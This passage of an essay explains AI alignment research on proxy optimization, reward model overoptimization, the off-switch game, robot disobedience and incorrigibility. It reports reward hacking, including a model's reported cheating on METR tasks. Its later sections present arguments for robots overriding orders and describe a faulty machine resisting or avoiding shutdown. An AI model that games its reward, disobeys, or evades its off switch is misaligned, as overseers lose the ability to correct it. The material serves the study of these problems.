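| Answers generated | Score of the answer kept | Real quality of the answer kept |
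|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four tries, the program usually finds the best answer. With 100, it will probably also produce the rare bad answer that gets the highest score. The score increases with each row of the table, so someone who watched only the score would think the program was still improving.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimizing a proxy remains useful when extreme scores come mostly from extremely good results, but becomes useless or harmful when they come mostly from extreme errors in the measure. Chess engines don't have this problem because a win under the rules is the goal itself.

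### Ignoring some of the things people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when pursuing an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. In its model, people value several features of the world and always want more of each. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The machine receives an objective that includes only some of the features and pursues it as far as it can.

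Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so in the model the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement. The numbers below are invented to fit those formulas, with zero as the lowest possible value.

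| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped, because revenue and engagement start low and are easy to raise. Later it gives up a lot of diversity and well-being for small gains in revenue and engagement. It stops only when diversity and well-being, which its objective ignores, both reach their minimum, because until then it can cut one of them further and use the freed attention to raise revenue.

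Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions, regardless of which features the designers included or how the machine optimizes. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. This tends to hold when people value each extra unit of a feature less as they get more of it. The second is that at least one ignored feature can become bad enough.

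The theorem describes the end state of optimization and doesn't establish how soon harm begins. A real system may stop optimizing while it is still doing good, as in the second row of the table. Some features also improve together instead of competing. The result is therefore a stronger reason to distrust a fixed objective that a powerful system pursues indefinitely than to distrust every use of a proxy.

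*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for objectives that score outcomes instead of actions. Under conditions the paper calls natural, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose making the machine leave every ignored feature exactly as it was, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But designers would find it hard to protect a long list of features they never wrote down. Another remedy is to check the results regularly and change the objective or switch the machine off. In the example, someone who noticed diversity falling at the halfway point could add it to the objective, even if the machine were better at choosing videos.

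This second remedy works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react, doesn't stop them from intervening, and doesn't waste resources. If a machine might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.

### Optimizing a learned measure

Developers often can't write down what makes a chatbot's answer good, so they have people compare pairs of answers and train a program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI measured how far developers can raise these scores before the answers get worse.

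Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the role of the humans. Its choices were the training data for smaller reward models. The team optimized answers against a small model and checked the results with the large one. When they generated n answers and kept the one the small model scored highest, the true score followed this curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

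Here d measures how far optimization has moved the answers from the system's original behavior, α describes the initial gain, and β how quickly that gain fades. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains the chatbot itself, produced a similar rise and fall in the true score.

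Random errors in a reward model would make the real gains smaller than they appear, but wouldn't usually reverse them. Gao and colleagues think the reversal occurs mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores long after the extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

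*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall when developers train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much additional data helps, using a far larger model as the judge and varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. In the simplest version of their formula, 500 times as much data raises the gain by only about 40 percent. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for their smallest reward model, so the exact curve is uncertain, but with either curve, extra data soon adds little.

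Aouad and colleagues also cite ways to reduce the harm, including combining several reward models and scoring cautiously. According to the title of one paper they cite, combining models doesn't eliminate the problem. Developers also no longer rely only on human comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists AI-written labels and automatic checks as other sources of reward, but both can be wrong too.

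All three experiments used a model as the standard of truth, so they can't measure the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. An AI that knows more than its reviewers could exploit this gap in less obvious ways, and collecting more opinions from the same reviewers wouldn't correct it.

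### Whether more capable systems do worse

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine combinations of a simulated task and a faulty objective. More capable agents generally scored higher on the faulty objective and lower on the true one. In four of the nine, the true score dropped suddenly once the agent passed some level of ability. In most cases the two scores had been strongly correlated, so extrapolating from the earlier trend would have given no warning.

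Other evidence suggests that more capable models don't always exploit a flawed objective more. Gao and colleagues compared chatbots of two sizes and found that the larger one exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one did. *SpecBench* (2026) compared how well coding agents did on visible tests with how well their programs met the full specification. The gap was smaller for stronger models, apparently because they were better at working out what the tests were for, but even the strongest had one.

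These results are compatible because "more capable" can mean searching harder for a high score, which finds more of the proxy's errors, or understanding the task better, which may lead a system to do what its users meant even where the tests don't require it. Better understanding helps only if training makes the system act on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks shows that a very able model can still pursue a high score instead of what its users meant.

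### The off-switch game

A machine could also treat its objective as uncertain and let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a machine would have a reason to accept correction. The machine is considering an action whose value to a human, u, may be positive or negative. Its objective is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know u. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and let the human decide.

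Suppose first that the human allows the action only if u is positive. Let G be the expected gain, E[max(u, 0)], and L the expected loss, E[max(−u, 0)]. Acting is worth G − L, and stopping is worth 0. Deferring to the human is worth G, because the human blocks every harmful action. Deferring is at least as good as acting or stopping, and strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both a gain and a loss. Such a machine would gain nothing by disabling its off switch, even if it assigns a high probability to the action being good.

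Real people make mistakes. In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used, people make fewer of them when more is at stake. It is simpler to assume that the human errs with probability e whatever the stakes, which gives:

value of deferring = (1 − e)G − eL

Deferring is then better than acting when (1 − e)L is greater than eG. For example, if an action brings either a gain (G) of 10 or a loss (L) of 50, and the human's error rate (e) is 20 percent, deferring is better because (1 − e)L is 40 and eG is 2.

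| Chance of the loss | G | L | Value of deferring | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5 | 6.2 | 4 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.5 | 7.82 | 9.4 |

In the first case, a machine that always acted would be right 90 percent of the time and the human is right only 80 percent of the time, but the human is still worth consulting because each loss they prevent is five times as large as each gain they mistakenly block. In the second case, oversight blocks more in gains than it prevents in losses. Always acting and deferring to the human are equally good when the chance of a loss is 1 in 21. A larger possible loss can make oversight worthwhile again. With a 1 percent chance of losing 500, deferring is worth 6.92 on average and acting is worth 4.9.

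The second case is an argument for letting a reliable machine act alone, but only if its estimate of the risk is justified. If the machine estimates the chance of a loss at 1 percent when it is really 10 percent, it will act because it calculates an average result of 9.4. The actual average is 4, compared with 6.2 if it had asked. People deciding whether to stop checking therefore need evidence about the risk that is independent of the machine's estimate.

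Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine with too little confidence brings its users little benefit, and that the problem worsens when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that deferring can be irresponsible, as when a self-driving car lets a toddler traveling alone switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs the machine might hold and any pattern of human error.

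The game also assumes that the machine can learn about u only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better, by its own estimate, to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

### When a machine should disobey

A machine that learns what its user wants may sometimes do better by refusing an order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to estimate the person's preferences and acts on the estimate. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the second robot has the right model of what people might want, it does better on average, entirely because of the orders it disobeys. Its advantage grows as the person's orders get worse, although it also takes longer to learn from them.

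A robot's advantage over one that simply obeys can disappear if its model of what people want leaves something out. Suppose a passenger asks a self-driving car for a slow route without bends because she gets carsick. A car that considers only time and cost will treat the order as a mistake. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the one that always obeyed.

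Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks whether the orders fit its model. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should meanwhile make them err toward obedience.

### A machine that is confident and mistaken

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these results assume the machine does not seriously misunderstand human goals. People want an off switch mainly in case the machine does misunderstand their goals.

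In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one either gains 2 or loses 50, depending on what the human prefers. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the machine count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty machine is uncertain which preference the human has, but it calculates that the risky action is better either way. No order changes that calculation, so the machine carries on when told to shut down.

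The loss occurs in 5 percent of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the machine can gain in all the others. If the machine must shut down when ordered, the human can stop the faulty version, and the average result becomes a gain of 0.9. But a machine that can avoid being in a position where the off switch works will do so. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward makes even a machine that works properly switch itself off. If the machine gets the same total reward whether it shuts down or keeps running, any small benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to change its behavior.

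A faulty machine can also pass the trial period. Suppose it can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. Each time the human orders the better action, the machine records that it predicted the order correctly. After the trial, it keeps choosing the worse action with complete confidence.

Carey doesn't estimate how often such errors occur, and testing would probably catch an error as crude as a reversed sign. The objection is still strong because one important error is enough if the machine has no way of considering it. Carey recommends a shutdown mechanism so small and simple that people can verify it separately, much as mathematicians can examine Lean's kernel without trusting the program that wrote the proof. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the mechanism, but Carey doesn't say how to build such a machine.

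### Whether machines could know what people want

This problem might be temporary. People state their goals badly, forget things and sometimes choose against their own interests. A machine that had learned from millions of people might guess, before the passenger thinks to mention it, that she gets carsick. The *SpecBench* results fit this view, since better models were also better at inferring what an incomplete set of tests was meant to check. If this progress continues, a machine's understanding of a goal could become more complete than any instructions its users would write.

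Behavior alone may not reveal the goal, however. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when the same action is best under two different goals, it can leave a machine unsure which goal the person has, even if the person never makes mistakes. If someone's fastest route to work is also the cheapest, taking it doesn't show whether they care more about time or money. The machine could ask, or wait until the fastest route is no longer the cheapest. Separating goals from mistakes is harder. A smoker who says she wants to quit but buys cigarettes every day might be failing at her real goal or misdescribing it, and her purchases fit both explanations.

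Nobody can look up the right answer to check a machine's inference about what a person wants. Predicting people's choices is an imperfect test, because a machine could predict every cigarette purchase and still be wrong about what the smoker wants. A better test would randomly give people either what they asked for or what the machine inferred they wanted, then ask them months later whether they were satisfied. They shouldn't know which they received. This could work well for travel plans or a reading list, where the person can try the result and change it.

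Satisfaction is also a proxy, and a machine could raise it by changing what people want or hiding what they have lost. The test would need measures that the machine wasn't trying to improve, and people who could withdraw the machine if those measures got worse. The test is unsuitable for irreversible decisions. It also fails for collective goals that people disagree about, such as those of immigration policy, because a machine that perfectly understood what each person wanted would still have to decide whose wishes should prevail.
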